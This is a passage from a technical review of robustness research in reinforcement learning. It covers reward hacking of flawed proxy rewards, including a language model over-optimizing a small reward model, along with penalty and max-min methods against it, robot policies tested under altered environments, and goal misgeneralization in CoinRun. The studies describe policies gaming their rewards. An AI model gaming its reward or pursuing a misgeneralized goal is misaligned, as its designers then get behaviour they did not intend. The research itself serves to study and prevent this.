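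The robot draws a sample of possible weights and picks the route with the highest worst-case return across the sample. Averaging over the sample would not make it cautious, because the route with the best average return is the best route for the average weights. In an invented example, each ordinary step has a reward of −0.1, the direct route has 8 ordinary steps and 2 over lava, and a detour has 16 ordinary steps. The written reward gives lava a weight of zero, so the direct route returns −0.8 and the detour −1.6. If the sampled weights for lava run from −5 to 5, the direct route's worst return is −10.8, while the detour's is still −1.6, so the robot takes the detour.

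Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline. If an arbitrary choice of scale gives one route a value of zero under every sampled weight, the planner will pick that route unless another has a value above zero under all of them. The robot's average behavior on the training map worked best as the baseline in the experiments.

The cautious robots crossed lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when no feature identified lava and the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target first labeled each cell, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. It requires the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the available features. It also has to solve many planning problems,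 which limits it to small environments.

### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* replaces the training map with a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It computes the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward over state-action pairs sampled from the reference policy. The proxy counts as reasonable if $r$ is positive. The paper uses the stricter meaning of reward hacking, in which the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

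The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never encounters. In the traffic simulator, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. People almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation contains no information about a policy that makes cars do this.

The remedy is a penalty on unfamiliar behavior. Let $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\text{ref}}$ be the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy, each scaled to sum to 1. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

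$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

In the earlier example, the human operators took the ramp on 2 trips in 100. If each trip counts as one choice, a policy that takes the ramp on 4 trips in 100 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that takes it on 80 in 100 has a divergence of 31. If the operators had never taken the ramp, a policy that took it even once would have an infinite divergence.

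The method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximizes

$$J(\pi;\text{proxy})-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty. Nobody can add up the divergence directly in a large environment, so ORPO trains a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart, and estimates the ratio of the occupancy measures from its output.

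Language-model training already uses a similar penalty, which compares the two policies' action probabilities, usually by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing their occupancies instead, using the chi-squared divergence. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy increases with this drift. The chi-squared divergence also penalizes behavior that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily. If the new policy does something a thousand times as often as the reference policy, each occurrence adds about 7 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

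The tests used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators of Pan and colleagues, but with the two glucose rewards swapped, so that the proxy is the cost of treatment and the true reward is the patient's health. In a fourth task, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, and the proxy gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. In the fifth, a language model answers prompts, and its answers are scored by a small reward model for the proxy and a much larger one for the "true" reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

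| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its proxy reward. ORPO beat the reference policy in all five tasks, and in traffic and glucose it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 percent, so the penalty can also prevent most of the possible improvement. For single responses from a language model, penalizing differences in occupancy is the same as penalizing differences in actions, so the small gain there comes only from replacing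 KL divergence with chi-squared divergence.

These results are for the best penalty strength, which the experimenters found using the true reward. A designer without the true reward couldn't have made that choice.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same definition but applies the max-min objective to rewards instead of transition probabilities. The imaginary adversary can pick any reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy.

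The adversary's best choice has an exact formula. First normalize both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. The true reward then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{true}}=r\,R_{\text{proxy}}+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$$

$U$ is everything the designer wants that the proxy leaves out. Under the reference policy, it is uncorrelated with the proxy and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $E$ is the new policy's average proxy reward and $F$ is its average $U$, then the gain in true reward over the reference policy is $rE+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,F$. The designer can measure $E$ but not $F$.

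However, a policy that departs only a little from the reference policy can't change any average by much. For two uncorrelated, normalized quantities, $E^2+F^2\le\chi^2$. At worst, therefore, $F=-\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}$, which gives

$$\text{guaranteed gain}=rE-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}$$

If $r=0.6$, then $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.8$, and a policy with $E=1$ and $\chi^2=1.5$ has a guaranteed gain of $0.6-0.8\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.03. With more training, the policy might reach $E=2$ at $\chi^2=9$. The proxy reward has doubled, but the guaranteed gain is now $1.2-0.8\sqrt{5}$, or about −0.59. The true reward may still have risen, but the designer no longer has a guarantee that it did.

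*Correlated Proxies* proves a similar bound, $\left(E-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)/r$, which gives 0.03 and −0.67 for the same two policies. The newer bound is never lower, because it is the exact worst case. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, $E>\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies. For any $r$ below 1, *Correlated Proxies* also constructs a small problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

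### What the max-min tests found

Liu and colleagues trained policies on the same five tasks. They also ran ORPO in its original form and with a more thoroughly trained discriminator. Running both versions separates the effect of the new objective from the effect of better estimates. The true rewards below are in each task's own units, with glucose in thousands. The worst-case scores are in standard deviations, and the reference policy's worst-case score is 0 by construction.

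| Task | Reference, true | ORPO, true | ORPO with better discriminator, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
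| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies beat the reference policy on true reward in every task, while the original ORPO fell below it in the pandemic task. ORPO earned more true reward than max-min in traffic, tomato watering and the language-model task. Max-min did better in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but ORPO with the better discriminator nearly matched it there, so most of max-min's advantage probably comes from estimating the divergence more accurately. The extra discriminator training raised the training time for glucose from about 7 hours to 37.

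Max-min has better worst-case scores than the other methods in every row, by a factor of more than 80,000 in the pandemic task. The comparison is lopsided, though, because Liu and colleagues trained the max-min policies for this score and chose their settings by it. All the scores are also negative. A policy identical to the reference would have scored 0, so each max-min policy did worse on its own objective than the reference policy, even though training started from that policy in traffic, pandemic and glucose. Errors in the estimated divergence are a likely reason. The good true rewards in the table are therefore evidence that the method can work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

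Because an adversary that can choose any reward can choose absurd ones, Liu and colleagues also test a second version, which restricts it to weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. This version earned the highest true reward in the pandemic task (−9.90) and nearly matched ORPO in traffic (−675). The weights also show the designer which features the adversary exploits. In traffic, the adversary usually put the most weight on the gap between cars, which suggests checking that term of the reward first.

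The guarantee for these policies held only if the designer had already listed every feature that mattered. When the adversary could use only the proxy's features, the policies' worst-case scores were positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When it could use the true reward's features, which include some that the proxy lacks, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

### Scoring a frozen policy on many plausible rewards

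Liu and colleagues also tested policies on many randomly sampled rewards, which is less harsh than testing on one worst case and broader than testing on one true reward. They drew weights for the true reward's features at random, each between 0 and 1, and kept the weight vectors whose rewards had a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They collected 1,000 such rewards for each value of $r$ and computed the mean and spread of each frozen policy's return across them. Since every sampled reward is a weighted sum of the same features, an evaluator can record the policy's feature totals once and score it on all 1,000 rewards without running it again.

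For most values of $r$ in the traffic and pandemic tasks, the max-min policies had the highest average and the smallest spread. This is better evidence for the method than its worst-case scores, because the test covers correlations other than the one used in training. But the sampled rewards are all built from features the experimenters chose, and they are not rescaled, so rewards with large weights count for more in the average.

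Tomato watering has no convenient features, so Liu and colleagues added random noise to the proxy and kept 20 versions. They used the unaltered proxy to score any state-action pairs that were missing from the reference policy's records. Max-min again had the highest average, but this test can't reveal reward hacking in unfamiliar situations because it scores them with the original proxy.

### What the guarantee depends on

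The bound depends on $r$, which can't be known without the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling a sample of state-action pairs with their true reward and computing a confidence interval for the correlation. If 100 independent labels give a correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. For the policy with $E=1$ and $\chi^2=1.5$, the guaranteed gain is −0.17 at the lower end and 0.22 at the upper end, so 100 labels are too few to tell whether the policy is safe to prefer. The real uncertainty is larger because consecutive steps of an episode resemble each other.

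A poor choice of $r$ can make the trained policy earn less true reward than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four simulators. Only 13 of the 36 combinations earned more true reward than the reference policy. In traffic, only the policies trained at $r=0.3$ and $r=0.4$ did. In tomato watering, the true reward was 8.24 at $r=0.4$ but 0.16 at $r=0.7$, against 5.96 for the reference policy. ORPO at matching settings did about equally well, beating the reference policy in 15 of 36 combinations, though those settings covered only a narrow range of penalties.

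To choose among the nine values of $r$ without the true reward, Liu and colleagues looked mainly at worst-case scores. The value they chose gave the best or nearly the best true reward in three of the four simulators. But in the glucose simulator they chose 0.9, which gave a true reward of −48.2 thousand, when 0.8 would have given −33.3 thousand. The scores at different values of $r$ aren't really comparable, because a higher $r$ usually gives the adversary less freedom. For example, the same traffic policy scored −2,795 at $r=0.1$ and −22 at $r=0.9$.

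The contribution of rare behavior is the hardest part of the divergence to estimate. Suppose the reference policy visits some state-action pair once in a million steps and the new policy visits it once in a thousand. That pair alone adds about 1 to $\chi^2$, enough to cancel the guarantee in the first worked example. Yet a sample of 100,000 steps from the reference policy has about a 90 percent chance of not containing the pair. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no pairs that the reference policy had never visited, and Liu and colleagues could not tell whether no such pairs existed or the discriminator had missed them.

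Finally, every guarantee is relative to the reference policy. The experiments used reasonably good reference policies, such as imitations of a standard model of human driving and of a clinically tuned insulin controller. If the reference policy instead keeps a delivery robot at its dock, beating it means little, and any policy that makes a delivery differs too much from it to have a guarantee.

### Ensembles and discounting for disagreement

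Other methods need neither a value for $r$ nor a reference policy, and treat disagreement between reward models as a sign that the reward may be wrong. A *reward ensemble* trains several reward models on the same task and combines their scores. If only one of five models overrates long answers by 5 points, averaging reduces the error to 1 point, but if all five learned the same mistake from the same data, the error stays at 5 points.

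Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble on the language-model task, averaging the scores of five copies of the small reward model trained with different seeds. The resulting policy had a true reward of 16.12, barely above the reference policy's 15.97 and below both max-min and ORPO. It also had the highest proxy score of the three, as one would expect if the five models shared most of their errors. The test covered only one ensemble of very small models. Taking the lowest of the five scores would be more cautious than averaging, but it wouldn't correct an error that all five models share.

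Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two kinds of disagreement. Several networks estimate the value of each action, and several simulated human annotators rate its reward. The agent then picks the action with the highest discounted value:

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the spread among the networks and $\sigma_h$ is the spread among the annotators, while $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the discount. With $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, an action valued at 4 with spreads of 1 and 3 scores 0.8, so the agent prefers an undisputed action valued at 2.

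If values are negative, the formula raises the scores of disputed actions instead of lowering them. A disputed action valued at −4 then scores −0.8 and ranks above an undisputed one valued at −2. Singha's proof that more disagreement lowers the score covers only positive values.

The main test is a grid with a goal worth 10 and a trap that seems to be worth 4 but does harm. An ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times. Measuring disagreement without acting on it reduced visits only to 13.5. Discounting for disagreement among the annotators reduced them to 9, discounting for disagreement among the networks reduced them to 4, and doing both reduced them to about 0. The agent avoided most of the harm, but its true return was still negative, rising from −19.8 to −4.0. Singha reports an average gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of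 −4.0 imply a gap of at least 13.1.

Singha also programmed the annotators to disagree about the traps. One rates them soberly, one finds them mildly attractive, and one gives erratic scores. The experiment therefore shows that discounting helps when people disagree about the flawed part of a reward. If all the annotators had liked the traps equally, $\sigma_h$ would have produced no discount.

In a further test on a simulated two-legged walker, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a policy trained separately with a penalty on jerky movement also scored about 108. But an agent that learned slowly could have ended with a similar return. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure the walking itself, for example how jerky it was.

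## Experiments that change the environment after training

These experiments treat the reward as correct and change the environment, which stayed fixed in the experiments on flawed rewards. An experimenter trains a policy, usually in the nominal environment, freezes it so that it stops learning, and runs it in altered versions of that environment. The experimenter usually changes one component at a time, with increasing severity, and then changes several together. Because the policy and the reward stay the same, the altered environment is the cause if the return falls by more than the usual variation between episodes.

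Chen and colleagues ran a particularly broad comparison of this kind in RobustRLlib, a library of 23 algorithms, 17 of them designed for robustness. The earlier benchmarks they list evaluated at most four robust methods each. In the main experiments, they trained each algorithm with five seeds. Of the 273 test conditions, 220 change a single property at one of four levels of severity, 44 compare different kinds of change, and the other nine include combined changes.

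*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark with more than sixty tasks, distinguishes between adding a disturbance only after training and including it during training as well. The first protocol tests whether a policy can withstand a disturbance that was absent from its training, while the second tests whether an algorithm can learn to cope with one. In tests on a simulated running robot, performance fell faster when the noise was new to the policy.

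### Random, adversarial, fixed and time-varying changes

An experimenter also has to choose how the change varies over time and whether it responds to the policy. Chen and colleagues tested several versions on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot.

| Kind of change | Example on Hopper |
|---|---|
| Random | Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on every observed number, redrawn at each step |
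| Adversarial | At each step, a search for the observation errors of at most 0.05 that change the policy's action most |
| Fixed | Motors at 80 percent of their normal strength for the whole episode |
| Time-varying | Motors that weaken from 100 to 80 percent over 1,000 steps, or a 60-newton push lasting 12 steps out of every 250 |

The adversarial errors are smaller than the random ones because an adversary can coordinate them. Suppose a motor command changes by $w$ for each unit of change in any of the 11 numbers that Hopper observes. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 partly cancel, so the command typically moves by $0.10\,w\sqrt{11}$, or about $0.33w$. An adversary picks the sign of each error so that they all push the command the same way. It needs errors of only 0.03 to move the command by the same amount, and it can repeat the attack at every step.

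Even this attack may not be the worst case, because the largest change in an action may not lower the return most. Gu and colleagues instead used a language model as the adversary against a simulated four-legged robot. The model received the robot's state and reward and wrote a falsified state, which did more damage than random numbers between 0.2 and 0.8. Attacks every 100 steps also did more damage than attacks every 500.

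### How the main remedies work

*Domain randomization* draws new physical parameters, such as gravity or friction, at the start of each training episode. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the results. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of environments and $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ is the uniform distribution over it, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\left[J(\pi;P)\right]$$

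*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark of six simulated control tasks, points out that this maximizes the average return and not the worst case. In the earlier example with ten floors, policy A averaged 86 and policy B averaged 84, so training on all ten floors equally often would favor A, even though A scores only 5 on fresh wax. The designer also has to choose the range of variation. One range in RRLS lets the mass of a humanoid's torso vary by a factor of 160, and a policy that has to work across that whole range may do worse at the normal mass.

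*Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the random sampling but makes the value estimates more pessimistic. It gives more weight to outcomes below the current estimate than to outcomes above it, which moves the policy towards robustness to bad environments.

*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL) trains a second network, the adversary, to push the robot's body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's return, so it learns to push where and when the robot is most vulnerable. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, holding one fixed while the other learns. In Chen and colleagues' version for Hopper, the adversary can apply up to 5 newtons to the foot. The policy gets more practice on its current weaknesses than it would with random pushes.

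The alternation can make training unstable, because the robot faces a different environment each time the adversary changes, but its value network receives no information about the change. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with M2TD3, which gives the value network the altered physical parameters as an extra input. The method in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) instead searches for a bad environment, holds it fixed while the policy trains, and then searches again. A version that used a grid search had a normalized worst-case score 2.04 times that of M2TD3 on average. But a grid search becomes impractical when many parameters can vary, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

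*Alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA) applies the same kind of game to observations. The adversary changes what the policy sees, within a fixed limit, but does not change the robot's body. A policy trained this way learns to act sensibly under the most damaging sensor errors the adversary has found.

*Smoothing* makes the policy less sensitive to small observation errors. One version subtracts a penalty from the training objective:

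$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat s$ is the state $s$ with an error of at most $\epsilon$ in each number, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a delivery robot turns sharply left when a wall is less than 50 centimetres away and sharply right otherwise. A sensor error of 2 centimetres can then reverse its steering. The penalty favors steering that changes gradually with distance, although this can hurt performance when a small difference in the state calls for a different action.

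A variant called ATLA-SA combines the observation adversary with smoothing and a memory of the last 100 steps. Memory gives a policy some chance of detecting a persistent error from its effects.

### What the broad comparison found

Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones in the 220 conditions that change one property. They used a scale where 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is usually that of an expert or well-trained one. The robust methods scored higher at every level of severity, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the harshest. Both groups scored lower as severity rose, so the robust methods may have kept their relative advantage even though their lead in points shrank. For example, a lead of 60 to 50 and a lead of 30 to 25 would both be 20%.

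Part of the lead comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Three offline methods that use generated experience beat the average standard method by 9.8 points. All three build on the same strong standard algorithm, and they beat that algorithm by only 2.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Among online methods, those that alter the training environment beat their underlying algorithms by 6.6 points on average, and those that alter observations or the learning procedure did so by 5.5, with both intervals excluding zero. The gains over the underlying algorithms are better estimates of what a designer could expect from adding robust training to an existing algorithm.

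Even these comparisons aren't entirely equal. The two ATLA methods trained for about 5 million steps, following their original settings, while the standard algorithm they build on trained for 2 million. On the walking and running tasks, the domain-randomized policy was trained with gravity, body size and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest test used 0.9 and 1.1, which are within that range. This overlap can explain only a little of the group's overall lead, because domain randomization is one of its 14 methods. If all methods count equally, an unfair advantage of 28 points for that method would raise the group's average by only 2 points.

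The four severity levels are also rough. Chen and colleagues define them separately for each task and property, generally by distance from the normal value. In a reaching task, doubling the motor strength is therefore at the harshest level and cutting it to one tenth is one level below, because 2 is further from 1 than 0.1 is. The weaker motor may well reduce the policy's performance more.

Chen and colleagues found that a method's target didn't reliably predict where it did best. Among online methods, domain randomization did best under changes in dynamics and ATLA-SA under changes in observations, which are the changes they target. But domain randomization also did best under delayed commands, and ATLA-SA under disturbed actions, although neither method targets those changes. RARL also targets dynamics but didn't lead there, and among offline methods the leader varied from one kind of change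 to the next. A method's target is therefore a useful first guess, but testing is still necessary. Nearly all of these tests used Hopper, so other robots could produce a different ranking.

### Several changes at once

For the combined tests, Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one while changing several components at once. On Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the torso, added noise to the motors and delayed the commands. On Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target, they varied masses, damping and motor strength, added sensor noise, made the control rate irregular and moved the target by 25 centimetres.

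In both tasks, combining the changes lowered scores more than any single kind of change did, and both methods fell below half their nominal score. On Hopper, delay alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over, and altered dynamics lowered it even more. Moving the target on Pusher reduced the score by only about a quarter.

A large combined loss also doesn't show that the changes make each other worse. If each of five changes alone left 85 percent of the score and their effects multiplied, all five together would leave 44 percent. To show an interaction, an experimenter would have to compare the combined result with this kind of prediction.

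Chen and colleagues adapted the ranges from two published robot projects, and some are extreme. On Pusher, the mass of the arm's links is sampled log-uniformly from 0.03 to 32 times normal, so about four draws in five are below half or above double the normal mass. Poor performance under these conditions is little evidence of how the arm would handle a slightly heavier gripper.

### Whether equal noise is equally severe

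The running-robot experiment mentioned earlier, by Gu and colleagues, seems to allow a direct comparison between components, because it uses the same noise levels for each. The robot is HalfCheetah and the learning algorithm is PPO. Wibowo and colleagues calculated the percentage changes:

| Standard deviation of noise | On observations, after training | On actions, after training | On rewards, during training only |
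|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −84% | −34% | +18% |
| 0.15 | −89% | −47% | +10% |

For the last column, Gu and colleagues trained new policies with noisy rewards and ran them in the normal environment. A frozen policy doesn't use rewards to choose actions, so adding reward noise after training would change its recorded score but not its behavior. The last column therefore compares policies with different training histories, rather than showing how a disturbance affects one trained policy, as the first two columns do.

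The reward noise averages zero, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. It may have helped by increasing exploration during training. The gain could also be luck, since the experiment used only three seeds. Either way, the gain isn't evidence that PPO can tolerate a badly designed reward, because a systematic error doesn't average out.

The first two columns measure a frozen policy's losses, but the same noise level isn't necessarily equally severe for observations and actions. A HalfCheetah policy receives 17 numbers as observations and controls six motors. Noise of 0.10 on each number has a typical overall size of about 0.41 across the observations and 0.24 across the actions. The observations also mix positions and speeds, so an error of 0.10 may be large for a joint angle but tiny for the speed of a fast-moving leg.

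The policy can also amplify an observation error. If a motor command changes by 5 for each unit of change in a reading, an error of 0.10 in the reading becomes an error of 0.5 in the command, while noise of 0.10 added directly to the command stays at 0.10. Scaling the noise to each sensor's normal variation, as RobustRLlib can do, makes noise levels more comparable across sensors, but it still doesn't make sensor noise comparable with motor noise.

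### Changes while learning continues

In the grid-world experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, by contrast, the agents kept learning after the change. The table gives their average success rate, in percent, over the next 150 episodes.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of view shifts by one cell | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Obstacles begin to move | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| Trips start from a different side | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
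| The agent rounds the numbers it uses to choose actions | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| Rewards change | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| *Just before the change* | *95.8* | *81.3* | *73.3* |

Shifting the field of view hurt DQN and A2C the most but was the second mildest change for PPO. Moving obstacles hurt PPO the most, while DQN handled them comparatively well. A test that changes only one component would therefore favor the algorithms that handle that change well.

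PPO's success rate rose slightly after the shift in its field of view, but this doesn't mean the shift helped. When the change came, PPO was still improving and had been less successful than the others. Over the whole experiment, it did better in a comparison run without any change than in any of the altered runs. Small differences in the table aren't reliable, as with the adaptation scores from this experiment.

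The reward change shows most clearly how this protocol differs from testing a frozen policy, whose behavior would have stayed the same under the new rewards. The penalty for each move rose from almost nothing to a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal, and the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1. The success rate counts only whether the agent reached the goal, so it fell because learning from the new rewards changed the agents' behavior.

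### Robot policies that follow instructions

Newer robot policies are often *vision-language-action* models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They usually learn mainly by imitating demonstrations instead of maximizing a reward. An experimenter can still freeze such a policy and change its environment in the same way.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model called π0.5 on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight properties of a simulation. At the harshest levels, the model kept 95% of its nominal score under altered gravity but only 33% under blurred images. The score measures how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration, not how often the robot inserts the battery.

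This experiment also shows that the size of a disturbance is a poor guide to how much it harms performance. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the strongest blur altered the images by only 13 percent. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Blur removes the edges that the policy probably needs to locate the battery and its slot, while a brighter image still contains them. The experiment covers only one model and one task, so other policies may have different weaknesses.

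*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests many more policies. It extends LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) had criticized LIBERO for testing policies on nearly the same tasks they had trained on. Some policies with high scores made the usual grasping movement even after the experimenters removed the object, or moved almost identically when the instruction was nonsense. A policy can therefore score well on LIBERO without using all the information the tasks are supposed to require.

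The new benchmark applies 22 changes before an episode starts and 20 while the robot is working, on eight tasks reserved for testing. Across 17 policies, success rates fell by an average of about 32 percentage points when changes were made before the start and 26.5 when they were made during the task. The table shows five of the policies.

| Policy | Unaltered tasks | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
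|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained jointly on the original tasks | 92.5% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained with data from another robustness benchmark | 92.1% | 59.2% | 63.8% |

FastWAM beats π0.5 on the unaltered tasks but loses to it in both altered conditions. The last two rows suggest caution about training for robustness tests, because extra data from one robustness benchmark brought no improvement on another. The performance of the two policies that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* classes as robustness-oriented also fell slightly more than average in both conditions.

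An average over the 22 changes hides some very large differences between policies. One change to how the robot executes its commands reduced 15 of the 17 policies to a success rate of 5 percent or less, while X-VLA still succeeded 72 percent of the time and LingBot-VA 87 percent. An operator who expected that fault would need this result, which has little effect on the average.

The timing of a change can matter as much as its content, so testing a policy with changes made before a task starts can't replace testing it with changes made during the task, or vice versa. When the experimenters moved the container where the robot had to place an object, LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7 percent of the time if they moved it before the start and 29.2 percent if they moved it during the task. Timing had the opposite effect when they moved the camera, with success rates of 6.3 percent before the start and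 60.8 percent during the task. Perhaps moving the container late disrupts a movement already under way, while moving the camera late leaves the robot less of the task to do from an unfamiliar view.

### How closely simulated changes resemble real ones

All of these results depend on changes that an experimenter can program, and some of the most convenient ones are unlike the faults a real robot meets. For example, if sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and is drawn independently at every step, the average error over 100 steps is typically about 0.01, whereas a loose sensor can be wrong by the same amount all day. If a delivery robot's compass is off by 0.10 radians, the robot drifts about a metre to the side for every ten metres it travels. RobustRLlib can simulate a constant sensor offset, but none of its five observation tests on Hopper uses one.

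Altering gravity is also an indirect test, mainly standing in for heavier loads and simulator errors, since a robot on Earth never operates under gravity 40 percent stronger than normal. An extra load makes the robot both heavier and harder to accelerate sideways, but stronger gravity only makes it heavier. A policy that passes the gravity test could therefore still overshoot its turns when carrying a full load of parcels.

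Measurements from real machines can show which levels of a test matter. For the battery task, logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both match the second of Chen and colleagues' four levels, so the first level was easier than normal operation and the third and fourth were harder. A policy that fails only at the fourth level of delay may be good enough for this robot, but one that fails at the second would have trouble in normal operation.

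## Experiments in which training cannot tell two goals apart

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, as with the delivery robot that learned to go to blue doors instead of to addressees. Scoring behavior with the training reward also helps distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, because a policy that hacks its reward scores well, while the robot scores badly when it goes to a blue door that isn't the addressee's.

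### A coin that always lies on the right

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. An agent therefore earned the same reward whether it had learned to get the coin or to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

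An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often agents touched an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had a slight influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found almost the same score with a visible coin as with an invisible one.

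In this game, Langosco and colleagues sharply reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of training levels. Shah and colleagues instead spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of every level, and the resulting agents collected coins anywhere. A maze in which the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner required much more variety in training. The agent kept using the corner as a guide unless the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

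Sometimes the agent itself causes the change from training conditions. In another of Shah and colleagues' tasks, apples earn points, monsters cost points, and shields destroy monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step episodes, the trained agents destroyed the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training did contain evidence against preferring shields, since shields never earned points. But a policy that always preferred them did well within 25 steps, so training did little to change it.

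### How rare is too rare

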